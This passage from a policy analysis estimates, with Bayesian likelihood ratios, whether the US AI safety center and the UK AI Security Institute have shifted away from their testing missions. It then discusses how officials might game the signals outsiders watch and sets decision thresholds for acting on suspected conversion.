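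| Official wording | US | Toward promotion, through an added task | Ministers openly added a task beside the old ones | Moderate, 2 to 4 |
| | UK | Toward security, with bias excluded | Priorities followed the growing risks | Moderate at most, 2 |
| Budget | US | Toward promotion, in the reasons for the 2027 request | Agencies write requests to please the administration | Weak, 1.5 to 2 |
| | UK | Toward the original mission | The Treasury's description may not match the spending | Weak, 0.9 |
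| Staff | US | Toward White House control | Alarm about dangerous models | Weak, 1.5 |
| | US | Toward testing, in team duties and job advertisements | Other offices may do the promotional work | Weak, 0.7 |
| | UK | Toward continuity, under leaders from the founding period | They were the people available | Weak, 0.9 |
| Publications | US | Toward secrecy | Results could help attackers | Weak, 1.2 to 1.5 |
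| | UK | Toward continuity | Well-known reports may not be typical | Overlaps with the mix of work |
| Partners | US | Toward security and adoption, in new terms | The terms repeat the 2025 policy | Weak, 1.5 |
| | UK | Toward continuity | Joint work may continue out of habit | Close to 1 |
| Mix of work | US | Unclear; mostly evaluation, but only Chinese models in published assessments | Confidentiality terms | About 1 |
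| | UK | Toward the original mission, with unwelcome findings about American models | Foreign companies are easier to criticize | Moderate, 0.5 |

Multiplying all the American ratios gives between 5.7 and 19, but this counts some evidence more than once. The 2025 mission statement, the reasons for the budget request and the new partner terms all express one administration's policy. The publication halt and the informal reporting line involve some of the same White House officials. A more cautious researcher would keep one ratio from each group, 2 to 4 for the wording and 1.5 for the reporting line, and multiply them by 0.7 for the center's continued focus on testing. The product is 2.1 to 4.2, or about 3 to 6 decibels.

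| Starting odds of conversion | Counting every signal | Counting each source once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 39–68% | 19–32% |
| 1 to 3 | 65–86% | 41–58% |
| 1 to 1 | 85–95% | 68–81% |

The starting odds matter as much as the evidence, so a researcher should report results for several starting odds. The result also depends on how the researcher interprets the task that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added in 2025. If the researcher regards it as a typical open addition by a new government, its wording has a likelihood ratio of 1. With starting odds of 1 to 3, the probability then goes from 25 percent to 26 percent.

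### Verdicts on the US center

The US center meets Rocco and Thurston's first three conditions for conversion because it has broad goals, no statute and superiors who could redirect it. These conditions work like hoop tests, so meeting them shows that conversion was possible, not that it happened. The outcome is mixed. Officials have stated new goals and renegotiated the center's agreements, but most of the visible work is still evaluation.

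The main evidence for conversion is the task Lutnick added, with some support from the competitive aims in later documents and the informal reporting line to the White House. The evidence against it is that the new task has produced no published work, the center's teams still mainly test AI systems, and two of its reports include findings that favor Chinese developers. Records of staff hours would do most to change this verdict. If a third of the center's staff time went to lobbying foreign governments or marketing American models, conversion would be hard to deny.

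The center also doesn't meet the coding sheet's rule for reporting conversion. It published its last model assessment in July 2026, so a gap in publication could not reach the one year the rule requires before July 2027.

A narrowing of the mission explains a different part of the record. Rachovitsa, a human rights law scholar, argues in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that the American and British bodies now focus only on security risks, and that treating only "demonstrable" risks as real leaves other harms unstudied. The center's newer agreements fit that argument, but its task of opposing foreign regulation does not. A dated list of the center's completed evaluations, with the risks each covered, would largely settle whether its mission has narrowed. If the list included regular tests for loss of control, it would show that the mission is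 still broader than its description.

Layering best explains much of what has happened since June 2026, because none of the new measures required a change to the center's own mission. President Trump's June order called for a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity as well as the testing framework (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). In October Trump added another body, the Super Intelligence Force, which is led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

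However, the center still has a role in the testing framework, and the move of three of its senior officials to the White House suggests that it is not being sidelined. It is unclear who runs the tests that companies agree to before release. If the center runs most of them, the new bodies are supervising its work, but if the National Security Agency does, the center is losing its main function.

Directed secrecy also fits the reported order to stop publishing and the administration's refusal to release key documents about the framework. The order's text would help distinguish directed secrecy from conversion. If the order covered every result about American models, not only those on hacking and biology, the case for conversion would be stronger.

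A return to publishing would not rule out conversion, since promotional work can also be published. In a press release, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) argued for publication partly because the center's research "deepens America's AI competitive ecosystem".

The evidence so far suggests that open revision explains most of the changes in 2025, and that layering combined with directed secrecy explains most of those in 2026. Conversion may have occurred, but the evidence does not prove it.

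### Verdicts on the UK institute

The UK institute also meets Rocco and Thurston's first three conditions, since a minister could narrow its remit with a press release in 2025. But it has stayed closer to its original mission, because it still tests advanced models, publishes results and warns governments about them.

The UK institute's mission is best described as narrowed. Its remit now excludes bias, and Rachovitsa found that its public materials had also replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropped references to unequal outcomes. Rachovitsa's claim that the institute covers only security goes too far, though, because ministers kept loss of control within its remit. The institute also helped lead the second and third joint testing exercises of the international network of safety institutes, which the United States did not join. How much the exclusion changed depends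 on how many staff worked on bias before February 2025. If the government closed an active team, it ended work that the founding paper had named, but if nobody worked on bias, it changed only the institute's description.

Conversion is much less likely at the UK institute. Starting odds of 1 to 3, multiplied by likelihood ratios of 2 for the wording, 0.5 for the unwelcome findings, and 0.9 each for the budget and the leadership, give a probability of about 21 percent. Proof that ministers had blocked a critical report on a British company's model would raise that probability considerably.

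Layering could happen in the future if the planned AI Biosecurity Lab took over the institute's biological testing, which was part of the institute's original job. There is little sign of directed secrecy, but a count of completed and published evaluations would help test that too, because the institute could be publishing most of its findings or only a small and unusually safe selection.

### When officials know which signals people watch

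Officials who know how outsiders detect conversion can avoid the obvious signs. They can leave the mission page unchanged, protect the total budget and publish token evaluations, such as a quick run of public benchmarks on a model that has been on sale for months. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported a similar worry among critics of the June 2026 order, who warned that it might offer only "performative reassurances" while changing little about how and when companies deploy models.

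Reassuring evidence is less informative when officials game it. Suppose 90 percent of faithful testing bodies publish regularly, compared with 30 percent of converted ones. The likelihood ratio for regular publication is then 0.33, which would lower the probability of conversion from 50 to 25 percent. If officials learned to publish token evaluations, and 80 percent of converted bodies published regularly, the ratio would rise to 0.89 and regular publication would lower the probability only to 47 percent.

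People who want to raise an alarm can distort the signals too. Unhappy staff can leak the most worrying version of an event, and advocates for more funding have a reason to call a body "gutted" before anyone has lost a job. Researchers should be equally careful with alarming and reassuring evidence.

One reply is to rely on signals that are hard to fake. A finding that embarrasses the government or a domestic company is useful because officials who had converted a body would usually want to suppress such a finding. But they can allow a small embarrassment to make the body look independent, so the US center's finding that a Chinese model was cheaper is less convincing than a report of a serious flaw in a leading American product would be. A comparison of two bodies' findings on the same model is even harder to manipulate, because officials in one country would need help from the other.

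Legislatures can also fix reporting duties in advance. If they required the same figures on evaluations and staff hours every year, officials could not choose whichever measure looked best. The annual report in the draft bill for the US center would not prevent this, because the administration could still choose the metrics. Fixed duties become outdated as AI changes, so a sensible compromise would keep a few totals the same every year and let the body add others.

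Outside coders are the strongest protection if they can choose what to inspect. Suppose a body completes 40 evaluations in a year and 10 are token exercises. Coders who examine five at random have a 78 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10, and staff can't predict which evaluations they need to make look good. The coders would need security clearances, and a legislature's audit office should appoint them, because a minister could choose friendly ones. They could still miss conversion in which staff do every test properly but officials use the results for something else, so the inspection should also cover who received the results and how they used them.

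### False alarms and missed conversions

The probability at which someone should act depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If C is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of missing a real conversion, acting is worthwhile when:

probability of conversion > C ÷ (C + M)

A false alarm can hurt a body that is doing its job. Good evaluators may leave, companies may stop offering voluntary access, and politicians may cut the funding of a body they no longer trust. Repeated false alarms would also make people less likely to believe a true one.

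Missing a conversion could be worse. The public and other governments would rely on tests that no longer cover the most serious dangers, and companies could cite those tests as proof that their models were safe. The damage would also last, because a government can reverse an order in a day but may need years to rebuild a team of experienced testers.

Different actions call for different thresholds, because some do much less harm if the suspicion is wrong. The cost ratios here are illustrative.

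| Action | Cost of a false alarm compared with a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for staff hours and a dated list of evaluations | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Commission an outside review of unpublished results | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Declare that conversion has happened and stop relying on the body | 3 to 1 | 75% |

With starting odds of 1 to 3 and each source counted once, the probability that the US center has undergone mission conversion is between 26 and 58 percent, depending mostly on how the researcher treats Lutnick's added task. That range justifies an outside review but not a declaration of conversion. The probability for the UK institute is 21 percent, which justifies asking for records.

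A low threshold becomes more of a problem when someone watches many bodies. Suppose one of the ten members of the international network has converted, and a rule detects 80 percent of conversions but flags 20 percent of faithful bodies. On average it would flag 0.8 converted bodies and 1.8 faithful ones, so only about 31 percent of its alarms would be correct. Such a rule can help decide which bodies to question, but an alarm alone isn't enough reason to stop trusting one.

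The thresholds should also fall as AI models become more dangerous, because missing a conversion then does more harm. If that harm doubled while the harm from a false alarm stayed the same, the threshold for declaring conversion would drop from 75 to 60 percent, just above the top of the US center's range.
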